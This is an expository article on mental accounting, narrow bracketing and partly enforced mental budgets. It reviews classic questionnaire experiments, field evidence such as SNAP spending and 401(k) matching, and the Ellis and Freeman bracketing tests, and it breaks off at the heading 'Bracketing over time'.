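# Mental accounting and narrow framing as partly enforced internal budgets

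## What are mental accounts and narrow brackets?

Mental accounting is the practice of sorting money into categories, such as rent, holidays or gifts, and deciding how to spend within each category with little regard for the others. The American economist Richard Thaler made it the basis of a theory of consumer behaviour in the 1980s, building on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Narrow bracketing is the related habit of making each of several linked choices as if it alone determined the outcome. Both habits depart from the textbook economic model, in which a consumer has a single budget and a single ranking of everything it could buy.

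### The lost salmon and the lost ticket

Thaler (1985), in *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice*, began with four anecdotes. In one, two couples on a fishing trip send their salmon home by air. The airline loses the fish and pays them $300, and they spend $225 of it on dinner, more than they have ever spent at a restaurant. Thaler remarked that a yearly raise of $150 for each couple would not have led to the dinner, even though it would have been worth more. The couples spent the $300 this way because they had entered it under both "windfall gain" and "food".

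Their dinner violates the principle of fungibility, which holds that a unit of money is worth the same whatever its source, label or intended use. A more ordinary example is the tax refund, which many people treat as a bonus, as the St. Louis Fed's *How Mental Accounting Shapes Our Financial Choices* (2026) points out, although it is their own overpayment returned. Someone who treated money as fungible would use the refund as she would any other income of that size, probably to pay off high-rate credit card debt if she had any.

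The other standard example is a lost theatre ticket. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 200 people to imagine that they had paid $10 for a ticket to a play and discovered at the door that they had lost it. Only 46% said they would buy another. A separate group of 183 imagined arriving without having bought a ticket and discovering that they had lost a $10 bill. Of these, 88% said they would still buy a ticket. In both cases the person is $10 poorer and can see the play for another $10. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that a second ticket is charged to the same mental account as the first, which raises the play's cost in that account to $20, while the lost bill is not charged to any particular account.

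The principle at stake here is invariance, which requires that a preference between two options not depend on how they are described. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, had doubts about whether their own example violates it. Paying twice for the same seat may be more annoying than losing cash, and if annoyance counts as a real consequence, the two stories differ in substance and it is not inconsistent to answer them differently. They also gave both versions to the same people. Those who read about the lost bill first became more willing to replace the lost ticket, but reading about the lost ticket first did not make people less willing to buy a ticket after losing the bill. Respondents apparently came to see the lost ticket as lost cash, but not the reverse, which suggests that many of them regarded their first answer as a mistake.

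### How the accounts work

Thaler's 1999 review, *Mental Accounting Matters*, divides mental accounting into three components: how people evaluate outcomes, how they assign money and activities to accounts, and how often they balance those accounts.

People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they are used to or expect, and pay much less attention to their total wealth. Kahneman and Tversky drew the resulting value function as an S-shaped curve. Each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before it, and the curve is considerably steeper for losses than for gains, a property called loss aversion. In one sample of undergraduates, most would risk losing $10 on a coin toss only if they could win at least $30.

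With a curve of this shape, the value a person assigns to a set of outcomes depends on which ones they add together before evaluating them. Two gains x and y are worth v(x) + v(y) when evaluated separately, which is more than v(x + y) because the curve flattens as gains grow. Thaler asked 87 Cornell students who was happier, a man who won $50 in one lottery and $25 in another or a man who won $75 in a single lottery. Fifty-six chose the man with two wins, 16 chose the man with one, and 15 saw no difference. Tversky and Kahneman defined a mental account as specifying which outcomes a person evaluates jointly, how they combine, and which outcome counts as neutral.

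The neutral outcome can be a price. Thaler asked regular beer drinkers to imagine lying on a hot beach while a friend offered to fetch a beer from the only place nearby, and to state the most they would pay. The median answer was $2.65 when the place was a fancy resort hotel and $1.50 when it was a run-down grocery store, though the beer and the beach were the same. Thaler concluded that buyers compare what the good is worth to them with what they pay, and also feel pleasure or irritation at the deal itself, depending on the price they think normal for such a seller.

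Mental accounts also affect how large a saving seems. Tversky and Kahneman described a shopper about to buy a jacket and a calculator, who learns that another branch, 20 minutes' drive away, sells the calculator for $5 less. When the calculator cost $15 and the jacket $125, 68% of respondents said they would make the trip, but only 29% did when the two prices were swapped, although the drive, the saving and the total bill were the same. People evidently compared the $5 with the price of the calculator alone.

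These are questionnaire results, most of them more than forty years old, and some have held up better than others. Li and Feldman repeated 17 of the problems in Thaler's 1999 review with 1,007 Americans online, about 500 to each problem. *Mental accounting under the microscope* (Chambers, 2025) reports that they found support for 11, mixed support for three and none for three. They had trouble with the problem about a trip to save $5, and suspected this was because twenty minutes of driving may now cost more than $5. So the general phenomenon looks sound, but any one demonstration may depend on the prices and habits of its time.

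The second component, the assignment of money to categories, is where budgets come in. Some families put each month's pay into envelopes marked for particular uses; most, Thaler thought, do something similar less explicitly. He modelled them as follows. Let w be the total value that a shopper expects from a purchase and p its price. She buys if

w / p > k_it,

where k_it is a cut-off for category i in month t. A dinner out has to clear this month's cut-off for entertainment, a coat the cut-off for clothes. In effect k is the marginal value of money in that category, meaning the gain in utility from one more dollar there. A shopper who got the most out of her whole income would have the same k everywhere, since otherwise she could take a dollar from a category with a low k and spend it better in one with a high k. With equal cut-offs the categories would make no difference to what she bought.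 Thaler believed that they are not equal: he expected very high cut-offs for seductive or addictive goods, and low ones for things such as exercise and education that people think good for them in the long run. The model rests partly on open-ended interviews with families in 1982, which is reason to take it as a plausible sketch of household practice more than as a measurement.

How often people balance an account determines which past gains and losses affect their next choice. In another of Thaler's anecdotes, Mr. X is up $50 in a monthly poker game and calls a $10 bet with a queen-high flush. Mr. Y, who is even in the game, folds a better hand. Y's shares in IBM rose by $50 that day, yet he thinks he would have called too if he had been up $50 in the game. He keeps his stock market gain in a different account, as he does his winnings from earlier evenings. At the racetrack, the account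 seems to run for a day. Tversky and Kahneman considered a bettor who has lost $140 before the last race and is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1. If he closes his account at the end of the day rather than after each race, the bet is a chance to win back his losses and not just another long shot. Bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day.

### Budgets divide goods, brackets divide decisions

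A mental budget is a spending limit that a person attaches to a mental account. Suppose a household allows itself $600 a month for food and $200 for clothes. It makes its food choices jointly, and perhaps with great care, so that a roast on Sunday means lentils on Tuesday. But it does not consider whether the roast is worth more than a pair of shoes.

Narrow bracketing is distinct from mental accounting and means making each choice without considering the others. A narrow bracketer buys the roast on Sunday without thinking about Tuesday's meal, even though both meals come out of the same food money. A broad bracketer chooses by the combined outcome. A household can therefore bracket broadly within each of its budgets and still keep the budgets separate, and a person with no budgets can bracket narrowly. When the choices involve risk, narrow bracketing is usually called narrow framing, which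 means evaluating a gamble by its own gains and losses, apart from the other risks the person bears.

Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated narrow bracketing with purely monetary choices. They asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and then make both. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. In the first decision 84% took the sure gain, in the second 87% took the gamble, and 73% made both of these choices. Together, they give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The reverse combination, which only 3% chose, is $10 better either way, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When another 86 people saw the two combined gambles side by side, all of them picked the better one. In a version with stakes a fiftieth of the size,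 where one participant in ten played for real money, 60% of 126 people still chose the worse pair.

### What counts as consistent

The popular answer in that experiment is a dominated choice, meaning that anyone who prefers more money to less would be better off with another available combination. Dominance is a convenient test because economists can apply it without otherwise knowing a person's tastes. Most purchases are harder to judge, and for those economists use a utility function.

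A utility function assigns a number to every bundle of goods, with higher numbers for bundles the person prefers. The textbook consumer chooses quantities z to maximise U(z) while keeping total spending, the sum of p_i z_i, within income I. The problem has one utility function and one spending limit, and it does not include the source of the income. Economists who call her a utility maximiser claim only that one stable ranking would reproduce what she buys, and she need not have any such numbers in her head.

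Purchases refute that claim if they violate the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Suppose that in January a film costs $10 and a restaurant meal $20, and someone buys two films and four meals for $100. In February the prices swap, and he buys four films and two meals, again for $100. In January he could have bought February's bundle for $80, so he seems to prefer January's. In February he could have bought January's bundle for $80, so he seems to prefer February's. No single ranking fits both months. GARP rules out such cycles, including longer ones across many purchases. Purchases satisfy GARP exactly when maximising one utility function can explain them.

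Mental accounts could explain this shopper's purchases. Perhaps he set aside $20 for films and $80 for meals in January, and the reverse in February, and spent each allowance as well as he could. Blow and Crawford (2026), in *Observable Consequences of Mental Accounting*, worked out when this sort of explanation can be tested. With one account, it reduces to GARP. With as many accounts as goods, as in this example, it fits any purchases, so it explains nothing. With a number in between, data can contradict it, because the shopper must keep the same goods in the same accounts throughout. Each account then has its own marginal value of money, whereas the textbook consumer has a single one. In the older theory of two-stage budgeting, consumers also divide their income among categories and then spend within each, but the division itself has to be optimal. A mental accountant takes the division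 as given, so he can spend optimally within every account even when the sizes of the accounts are badly chosen.

A person who keeps such budgets can miss gains. Suppose the last dollar in a household's clothes budget brings one unit of utility and the last dollar in its food budget brings three. Moving a dollar from clothes to food would gain two units, but the household leaves it where it is. An available improvement that an agent doesn't take is called a forgone gain. A money pump is worse. It is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with less than it began with. In the classic example, an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for each swap to something it prefers. After three swaps it holds what it started with and is three cents poorer, and the trader can begin again. Someone who never moves money between her budgets may miss small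 improvements for years without being vulnerable to a money pump, though economists often treat the two as equally damning.

### Walls that hold in part

In another of Thaler's anecdotes, Mr. and Mrs. J have saved $15,000 towards a holiday home in an account that pays 10%. They buy a car for $11,000 with a three-year loan at 15%, although they could have paid from their savings and kept the difference in interest. Thaler explained that they did not trust themselves to refill the holiday account, whereas the bank would make sure they repaid the loan. Four years earlier, he and the economist Hersh Shefrin had described a person with such worries as a farsighted planner who has to contend with an impulsive doer.

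The couple's own reluctance kept the money in place, though no rule prevented them from withdrawing it. Such reluctance varies in strength. Enforcement here means whatever discourages or prevents the person who set up the accounts from moving resources between them. Its psychological part can be expressed as a transfer cost, the penalty a person feels for moving a unit of money from one account to another. If this cost is zero, money is fully fungible, and if it is infinite, the accounts are sealed. Many people presumably fall somewhere in between and will use the holiday fund to fix a broken boiler but not to pay for a weekend away.

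A label can also be weak because its owner would have followed it anyway. Blow and Crawford discuss Britain's Winter Fuel Payment, which older people receive in cash and may spend as they like. A pensioner may feel that she ought to spend all of it on heating. If her heating bill is well above the payment, the label changes nothing. It can alter her choices only if her heating spending exactly equals the payment, which may mean that she would rather have spent some of the money on something else.

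Partial enforcement differs from partial bracketing, in which a person gives some weight to the isolated choice and some to the combined outcome. Bracketing affects how people evaluate a choice, while enforcement can stop them from acting on that evaluation. For example, a woman may see that her clothes money would do more good in the food envelope and still not move it.

Theorists understand agents at either extreme fairly well. A person who moves money freely between accounts and ranks all options consistently has a unified utility function, a single function over her total holdings that accounts for all her choices. Someone who never moves money between accounts looks more like several separate consumers, each with a small budget. The person in between resists moving money, but only up to a point. She may have a single utility function that includes a preference for keeping accounts separate.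 Or she may have incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. Which kind of agent is she, and how can her partly enforced budgets harm or help her?

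## Do people really treat money as non-fungible?

The lost ticket and the $5 saving were questions about imaginary money, and people may be more careful with their own. Economists have therefore looked for mental accounts in real spending on things like groceries and petrol, and in pension contributions. These tests are hard to design because spending can change for other reasons. Suppose a government gives a family $100 a month in food vouchers, and the family then buys $30 more food than before. It may have done so because it is richer and richer families spend more on food, which economists call an income effect, rather than because the vouchers are labelled for food. Or it may have spent only $70 a month on food before and had to buy $30 more to use up the vouchers, in which case the restriction on them is a binding constraint.

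Inattention is harder to rule out. If nobody in a family notices that $100 in food vouchers frees up cash for other things, its spending violates fungibility even though nobody was reluctant to move money between accounts. To measure the effect of the label, a researcher has to compare the vouchers with $100 in cash among families that already spent more than $100 on food. Even this comparison may not show whether the families noticed that they had a choice.

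### Spending less because a budget is used up

In 1996 Chip Heath and Jack Soll asked people about hypothetical purchases and found that having already spent money on a category such as entertainment made them less willing to spend more on it. Someone who has just paid to see a basketball game might spend less because she has had enough entertainment for the week or because she has less money. To separate out these effects, Heath and Soll also asked about someone who had received the ticket as a gift and someone who had spent the same sum on something unrelated. Neither satiation nor the loss of income explained the whole drop in willingness to spend.

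These are still answers to questionnaires. Li and Feldman's *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, the main recent check on such questionnaires, was a mostly successful replication. It was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data, so the journal's decision did not depend on how many of the problems replicated.

Petrol purchases offer a test with real money. When the price of oil rises, regular and premium petrol tend to go up by about the same amount per gallon, so the extra cost of choosing premium stays the same. A driver who buys 50 gallons a month and pays $1 more per gallon is $50 a month poorer. She should switch to regular only if losing $50 a month in some other way would also have made her switch. In a 2013 paper, the economists Justine Hastings and Jesse Shapiro found that drivers moved to cheaper grades more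 than the loss of income could explain. They argued that people have a budget for petrol and buy a lower grade to stay within it. Inattention is a poor alternative explanation, because these drivers reacted too much to the price.

### Food stamps and cash

The most detailed evidence concerns the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the successor to American food stamps. SNAP gives poor households a monthly sum on an electronic card that they can spend only on groceries. About a fifth of American households received it in an average month of fiscal 2014. For most of them, the benefit is effectively cash. A household that spends $400 a month on food and receives $200 on the card can use the card for half its food and spend the $200 in cash this frees up on anything. Standard theory therefore predicts that the household will treat the benefit as ordinary income. Poor households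 spend roughly ten cents of an extra dollar on food, so its food spending should rise by about $20.

In *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, Hastings and Shapiro (2018) used purchase records from 2006 to 2012 for nearly half a million regular customers of a large grocery chain. They identified 24,456 households that had gone at least six months without using SNAP and then used it for at least six months in a row. Benefits averaged just over $200 a month. Within the first few months, these households' monthly spending on eligible food rose by about $110, while their spending on ineligible goods in the same shops rose by only about $5. In the main estimate, 59 cents of each benefit dollar went on additional food, with a standard error of less than a cent.

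Households do not join SNAP at random. Records from Rhode Island show that earnings fall and the number of young children rises around the time of enrolment. If these changes drove food spending, it should have drifted in the months before a household joined, but it hardly moved. Hastings and Shapiro also used two comparisons that do not depend on why people join. States approve households for fixed periods, usually a multiple of six months, so many leave as soon as a period ends. In the month after such a period, benefits fell by about $12 more than in the following month, and food spending fell by $6 to $7 more. Congress also raised benefits in October 2008 and April 2009, and Hastings and Shapiro estimated from those increases that each extra dollar of benefits raised food spending by 53 cents.

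They also needed to estimate how much of an extra dollar of cash people spend on food, and they used swings in petrol prices to do it. In 2007 the households that used the most fuel were paying almost $100 a month more for it, but their food spending did not visibly fall. The estimated effect of a dollar of cash on food was close to zero, and they could rule out anything above ten cents. They acknowledged that this estimate is weaker because people may not think of petrol money as ordinary cash, as their own 2013 paper had argued. The result doesn't depend on it, since earlier estimates for low-income Americans, made with other data and methods, range from 3 to 17 cents.

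Hastings and Shapiro's estimate was still 58 cents when they kept only households whose usual food spending exceeded their benefit by at least $100, which suggests that the restriction on the card was not binding. The estimate was also 58 cents in households with a single adult, so it does not come from couples in which one partner controls the card and the other the cash.

A more serious worry is that the records cover only one chain, and households might have moved their shopping there when they joined SNAP. National data from families who scan all their purchases suggest a shift of only about one percentage point of food spending among those who mainly used a grocery store. The shift would have had to be about 15 points for the results to be compatible with fungibility.

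Another possible explanation, impatience, made no difference in a simulation. A household that spends its benefits as soon as they arrive might buy too much food early in the month, but the predicted effect was 15 cents per dollar with or without impatience, because the benefit was too small relative to what these households wanted to spend on food anyway. Adding a mental account for food raised the prediction to 59 cents. The two economists called this specification post hoc. They had chosen the strength of the account to match the observed effect, so the match is not evidence that households keep such an account.

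Their findings on shopping habits are better evidence, because the model was not fitted to them. After households joined SNAP, the share of their food purchases that went to the shop's own cheaper brands fell by about 2.6% of its earlier level. The own-brand share barely changed for products that SNAP does not cover. Households also redeemed fewer coupons, and the drop was mostly in coupons for food. Someone who had become richer might stop hunting for bargains, but she would have no reason to stop mainly when buying food, so these households apparently valued a dollar saved on food less than a dollar saved on products such as soap.

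Interviews at a Rhode Island food pantry found a similar pattern. Fourteen SNAP recipients who also spent their own money on groceries were asked how they would use another $100. Ten mentioned food if the money came as benefits, and five if it came as cash. One would have bought more food with the benefits, but toilet paper, soap and medicine with the cash. Another realised that extra benefits would mean spending about $100 less out of pocket. The interviewers did not choose these people systematically, so the counts prove little, but the answers suggest that some recipients plan by label and that at least one understood that the money was interchangeable.

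Older research on food stamps is much less clear. One study found no change in food spending when Puerto Rico replaced food stamps with cash, though later reviewers doubted this finding. Two randomised experiments on the mainland also gave some households cash instead of stamps, but economists disagreed about whether the results were consistent with fungibility. Hoynes and Schanzenbach, who studied the original introduction of food stamps, estimated that households spent 16 to 32 cents of each benefit dollar on additional food. Their estimates were too imprecise to distinguish this from the 9 or 10 cents they estimated for cash. An analysis of a 2013 benefit cut gave an estimate of 30 cents, plus or minus 15. The 59-cent estimate is far more precise than any of these, but it comes from regular customers of a single chain in five states.

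Evidence from the pandemic supports the idea that people treat money as non-fungible. Digital Government Hub's *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent?* summarises a study of the emergency supplements paid during COVID-19. Recipients spent about $150 a month more on food at home, or roughly 50 cents of each extra dollar, with little sign of extra spending on anything else. Many families were eating at home more anyway, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers separated the effect of the supplements from that change.

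### Labels on money that people can spend freely

SNAP benefits are legally restricted, though the restriction rarely binds. A cash benefit labeled for a particular purpose can be spent on anything, so any effect must come from the label or from something else that changes when the benefit arrives.

In an early study of this kind, Peter Kooreman found in 2000 that Dutch parents spent a larger share of their child benefit on children's clothes than of their other income. His main difficulty was subtracting the income effect, which he did by assuming that clothing purchases rise with income in a straight line. If the true relationship is curved, or differs between families, the calculation can produce a labelling effect where none exists. Hastings and Shapiro designed their formal test of fungibility partly to avoid this problem. They let each household respond to income in its own way, and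 the extra response to SNAP did not shrink.

In 2014, Beatty, Blow, Crossley and O'Dea studied Britain's Winter Fuel Payment. People become eligible at a certain age, and a household's need for heating doesn't change abruptly at that age, so the researchers could compare households just above and just below the threshold. Recipients spent a much larger share of the payment on fuel than they would have spent of ordinary income. The design deals well with the income effect, and a spending restriction can't explain the result because pensioners could spend the money on anything.

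A label can affect almost everybody if it raises the amount people aim to spend, but if it only sets a minimum, it won't affect those who already spend more. Blow and Crawford pointed out that a minimum would not affect pensioners whose heating bills already exceeded the payment. Nor would it affect SNAP households that already spent far more than their benefit on food, yet those households responded as strongly as everyone else. They seem to have added the benefit to their usual food money and treated the total as their new target, which is how Hastings and Shapiro modelled it.

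Johannes Abeler and Felix Marklein tested labels more directly in a 2017 paper. They gave restaurant guests vouchers of equal value, some valid for the whole meal and some only for drinks. Guests usually spent more on drinks than the voucher was worth, so the two kinds were worth the same to them. Yet guests with drinks vouchers spent more on drinks than those with meal vouchers. Abeler and Marklein assigned the vouchers at random, so differences in income or thirst cannot explain the result. In a follow-up laboratory experiment, people with weaker mathematical skills were more likely to be influenced by the label. This suggests that some of them had not worked out that the vouchers were equivalent, so inattention or confusion probably explains part of the effect.

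Even a single word can apparently act as a label. *The role of mental accounting in risk-taking and spending*, a review of how people use windfalls, describes an experiment in which students received a refund from their university. Those who heard it called a "bonus" spent more of it than those who heard it called a "rebate". Both groups received the same sum from the same source, so neither income nor a constraint can explain the difference.

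### Small windfalls

Windfalls also test fungibility. According to the standard theory of saving, a person spreads unexpected money over the rest of her life, so finding $10 should have no noticeable effect on what she buys today. Early studies of larger windfalls seemed to conflict. American veterans who received surprise insurance dividends averaging $250 in 1950 spent a larger share of them than of their regular income, while Israeli families who received Holocaust restitution payments spent a smaller share. A later analysis of the Israeli data attributed the difference to the size of the windfalls, since people spend a smaller share of larger ones.

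*Mental Accounting and Small Windfalls* (Milkman, Beshears and colleagues, 2007) examined the effect of a $10-off coupon that new customers of a North American online grocer could send to someone else. The researchers followed 2,889 customers who used such a coupon in 2005 and compared each person's orders with and without it, 34,410 orders in all. With the coupon, customers bought $1.59 more groceries than usual, on an average order of about $150. Of that increase, $1.56 went on items that the customer bought in none of their other orders. Fruit and frozen seafood were among the categories that gained most, though the researchers considered this pattern only suggestive.

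A $10 coupon makes no real difference to the lifetime wealth of people who can afford grocery delivery, which rules out an ordinary income effect. The coupon didn't force anyone to spend more, since a typical order was fifteen times its value, and it left relative prices unchanged, unlike the $1 coupons for particular products in an earlier experiment. Milkman and colleagues argued, plausibly, that customers could not control when they received the coupon, but customers could still choose which order to use it on. Someone who saved it for a dinner party would produce the same pattern without any mental accounting. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 76 cents, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 10 cents to $3.

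### The company's shares in a retirement plan

In 2009 James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian published a study of an American firm's 401(k) plan, in which employees save for retirement out of their pay and the employer adds a matching contribution. Until March 2003, the firm put its whole match into its own shares. Employees chose the investments for their own contributions only, although they could sell the matched shares after receiving them. From then on, new members chose the investments for both parts at the same time.

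An employee who treated the plan as one pot of money would have counted the many company shares she already got from the match and bought few or none with her own contributions. *Goal-based portfolio selection with mental accounting* (Bayraktar and Han, 2026) reports that employees who joined in February 2003 put 23.2% of their own contributions into company shares, which the match raised to a total of 55.9%, while those who joined in March, under the new rule, chose a total of 22.5%. The February group put almost the same percentage of their own contributions into company shares as the March group chose for their total, as if the match did not exist.

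The fall from 55.9% to 22.5% overstates the effect of employees' own choices. The February percentages imply that the match made up about 43% of the money going into the plan, so even an employee who bought no company shares herself would have had that much of her new money in them. Of the 33-percentage-point gap, roughly 20 points came from the firm's rule and 13 from employees' failure to offset it with their own contributions. Employees could have undone those 20 points only by selling the matched shares.

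Income and taste are unlikely to explain the rest, because the two groups joined the same plan only a month apart, but inattention could. Bayraktar and Han attribute the result to a "mental cost" of combining the accounts, which includes the effort of recognising the total exposure, deciding how to offset it and making the change. That covers both failing to notice and being unwilling to act. If employees had strongly wanted to keep the two parts separate, they would presumably have continued to do so when a form asked about both, but they didn't. So the study is good evidence that people neglect one account when choosing for another, but rather weak evidence that they resist moving money between accounts they are thinking about.

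### The size of the effect

Households treat food benefits very differently from cash. If they treated money as fully fungible, a dollar of SNAP would add about 10 cents to food spending. If they kept benefits entirely separate and moved none of their own food money elsewhere, it would add a dollar. The estimate is 59 cents, slightly more than halfway between the two. Compared with cash, the food label adds 40 to 50 cents of food spending per dollar.

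Hastings and Shapiro also estimated how much discomfort it would take to produce such behaviour. In their model, a household would give up 0.84% of its consumption for a month to avoid falling $100 short of its target for food. They assumed that food made up 18% of total spending, and these households spent $469 a month on it, so the sacrifice comes to about $22, or roughly 22 cents per dollar transferred. That is high enough to discourage small adjustments but not to prevent a household from moving money for something it badly needs. The estimate assumes that reluctance explains the whole effect. If some households never noticed that they could move the money, the true figure is lower.

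The grocery coupon had a much smaller effect, about 16 cents per dollar, and raised the average bill by only 1%. Labels probably matter more when the money arrives every month and the label is hard to forget. Hastings and Shapiro found some sign that mental accounting is also a stable trait. Households whose choice of petrol grade moved more closely with the petrol price responded slightly more to SNAP.

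These figures are all averages, and an average of 59 cents could arise in different ways. Every household might shift some of its freed cash to other uses and leave the rest in food. Or about half of them might treat benefits exactly like cash while the others add the whole amount to their food budget. Only in the first case do households have partly enforced budgets.

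## How completely do people isolate one choice from another?

Averages are just as ambiguous for bracketing, because the same average can arise when everyone takes some account of their other choices or when a few people take full account and the rest take none. Economists have to test individuals to tell these cases apart, and until recently they could test individuals for broad bracketing but not for narrow bracketing.

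### A test that narrow bracketers can fail

Most people chose a dominated combination in Tversky and Kahneman's pair of gambles. That choice can show that someone did not bracket broadly, but it cannot show that she bracketed narrowly, because a narrow bracketer could give any of the four possible pairs of answers, depending on her taste for risk. When the gambles are for real money, most people avoid the dominated pair. 28% chose it when Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker paid subjects according to the outcome, and 32% did in a 2019 study by Alexander Koch and Julia Nafziger. The other subjects could have bracketed broadly or narrowly.

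Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, solved this problem by replacing the gambles with budgets. Each decision in their experiments has one or two parts. In each part the subject divides tokens between two goods, and her payoff depends only on her total from both parts. She can't move tokens between parts, so reluctance to transfer them can't affect her choices. A broad bracketer can still do better than a narrow one by coordinating her purchases across the two parts.

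Let x_1 and x_2 be her choices in the two parts and u her utility function. A broad bracketer makes both choices together so as to maximise

u(x_1 + x_2),

which amounts to picking the best total from the combined set of all totals within her reach. A narrow bracketer picks x_1 to maximise u(x_1) and, separately, x_2 to maximise u(x_2). A partial bracketer makes both choices so as to maximise

α[u(x_1) + u(x_2)] + (1 − α)u(x_1 + x_2).

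The number α is the weight on the isolated parts. She is a narrow bracketer at α = 1 and a broad one at α = 0. At values in between, she treats a good in one part as an imperfect substitute for the same good in the other.

Ellis and Freeman could test these models without knowing the utility function u. A narrow bracketer who meets the same budget in two different decisions has to divide it the same way both times, whatever the other part of each decision contains. A broad bracketer can divide it differently, but his totals have to be consistent across decisions, and he can never choose a total when another available total has more of both goods. The full tests apply a close relative of the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), treating each part as a separate purchase to test narrow bracketing and each decision's total as a single purchase to test broad bracketing.

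### Dice, sharing and fruit

Subjects completed the experiments on paper in two Canadian laboratories in 2019 and early 2020. Each subject made five decisions and was paid for one drawn at random, so she had no reason to coordinate between decisions. Before starting, subjects had to calculate the payment from a two-part decision in a quiz, and an experimenter explained any mistakes.

In the risk experiment, 99 subjects bought assets that paid out according to the roll of a die. In the first part of one decision, they had 10 tokens, each of which bought either $1 on a low roll (1 to 3) or $1.20 on a high roll (4 to 6). In the second part, they had 16 tokens, each of which bought $1 on either a low or a high roll. The most common response was to put 4 tokens on low rolls and 6 on high rolls in the first part, and 8 on each in the second. Together, these choices pay $12 on a low roll and $15.20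 on a high one.

A cautious broad bracketer would put all 10 tokens in the first part on high rolls, where they earn the extra 20 cents, and 14 of the 16 in the second part on low rolls. She would get $14 whatever the die showed, which is 40 cents more on average. Only one subject came close. The 10-token budget also appeared alone in another decision and alongside a different budget in a third, and 54 of the 99 subjects divided it identically in those two decisions. Ellis and Freeman calculated that random choices would match about 9% of the time.

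The second experiment had the same structure, but its 102 subjects divided money between two strangers. In the third, 101 subjects bought imaginary apples and oranges and received

pay = (2/5)(√apples + √oranges)²

in dollars. This formula told every subject what to want, which is why economists call the values "induced". In one decision, subjects had 30 tokens in a part where both fruits cost 3 tokens, and 24 tokens in a part where apples cost 3 and oranges 2. A narrow bracketer buys five of each in the first part, then four apples and six oranges in the second, and earns $15.96. A broad bracketer buys only apples in the first part and only oranges in the second and earns $17.56. Over the two-part decisions, the subjects whom Ellis and Freeman classified as narrow bracketers earned an average of $1.34 less than the broad ones.

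In each of the three experiments, 40 to 43% of subjects passed the full test of narrow bracketing, allowing for two errors of one line each on the answer sheet. With the same allowance, nobody passed the test of broad bracketing in the risk experiment, 10% did in the sharing experiment and 15% did in the shopping experiment. About half of the subjects failed both tests. Someone choosing at random would pass either test less than once in 10,000 attempts.

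### Selten's score

Partial bracketing fits more people than either narrow or broad bracketing, but this is expected because it includes both as special cases. Of the 63,468,735 possible combinations of answers in the risk and sharing experiments, six fit narrow bracketing exactly, 12 fit broad bracketing, and 35,797 fit partial bracketing for some value of α.

In 1991 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a way to compare theories that allow different amounts of behaviour. A theory gains points for fitting what people do and loses points for the share of all possible behaviour that it would also have fitted. Ellis and Freeman calculated such a score for each subject and model. They counted the slips the subject must have made if the model was right, then found the share of possible combinations of answers that would fit the model with the same number of slips. The score is one minus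 that share. For example, a subject's answers might fit partial bracketing perfectly but be two slips away from narrow bracketing. She would count as a narrow bracketer because only 606 combinations fit narrow bracketing with two slips, while 35,797 fit partial bracketing with none.

In the results below, the column for partial bracketing includes a variant in which the person takes her choice in the other part as given.

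| Experiment | Subjects | Narrow | Broad | Partial | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 99 | 78% | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| Sharing | 102 | 75% | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| Shopping | 101 | 67% | 27% | 5% | 1% |

For the three experiments together, Ellis and Freeman's 2020 draft reported 73% narrow bracketing, 14% broad and 5% partial. The version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024 has 74%, 13% and 6%, and the highest pass rate for broad bracketing rises from 15% to 16%, but these changes are too small to matter.

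The low count of partial bracketers depends on the scoring. In the risk experiment, 25% of subjects passed the test of partial bracketing with at most one slip and failed the other two tests. Someone answering at random would pass it only about three times in a thousand, so luck can't explain the 25%. Yet only 7% of subjects are counted as partial bracketers in the table. Some of the remaining subjects who passed may be narrow bracketers who made several slips, but others may have given a little weight to the other part.

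The shopping experiment provides a check that does not rely on the score. Since Ellis and Freeman knew the payoff formula, they could work out which α best fitted each subject. The best value lay in the range that includes 1 for 64% of subjects and in the range that includes 0 for 24%, and nobody's lay between 0.25 and 0.71. Hardly anyone, then, seems to weigh the two considerations about equally. But because subjects could buy only whole fruits, every α from 0.76 to 1 leads to the same purchases, so a "narrow" bracketer might still give the total a weight of almost a quarter.

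### Looking at both parts is not enough

Some subjects may have understood the problem but avoided the broad answer because they disliked putting everything on one good, which that answer requires in at least one part. Ellis and Freeman therefore relaxed one of their simpler tests of broad bracketing to accept choices within two tokens of the extreme. Even when they also allowed two slips, only 14 more subjects passed in the risk experiment and three more in the sharing experiment. Few subjects decided the part they started with in isolation and then adjusted the other part to it. In the fruit decision described above, one of the 50 subjects who started with the first part did this, as did six of the 51 who started with the second.

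Inattention explains only some of the narrow bracketing. Ellis and Freeman repeated the risk experiment online with 200 Americans, showing some of them the two parts of each decision side by side and others the parts on separate tabs. They also told some subjects to examine both parts before buying anything. Only two of the 200 were broad bracketers. Of the 102 people with tabs, 33 made a final choice in each two-part decision before they had seen both parts, so they could not have been bracketing broadly. But 28 had opened both tabs before choosing, and 21 of them were still narrow bracketers.

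An online version of the shopping experiment included a calculator. Sixteen of its 46 subjects used it to work out the pay for a total that neither part offered by itself, which suggests they were thinking about the combination. Nine of the 16 still bracketed narrowly and three broadly. In their 2020 draft, Ellis and Freeman suggested that narrow bracketing may be a heuristic rather than a preference: people may not know how to combine the parts, may not realise how much they would gain, or may want to keep the problem simple. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, though the calculator records make it unlikely that all narrow bracketers overlooked the other part.

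### Bracketing over time

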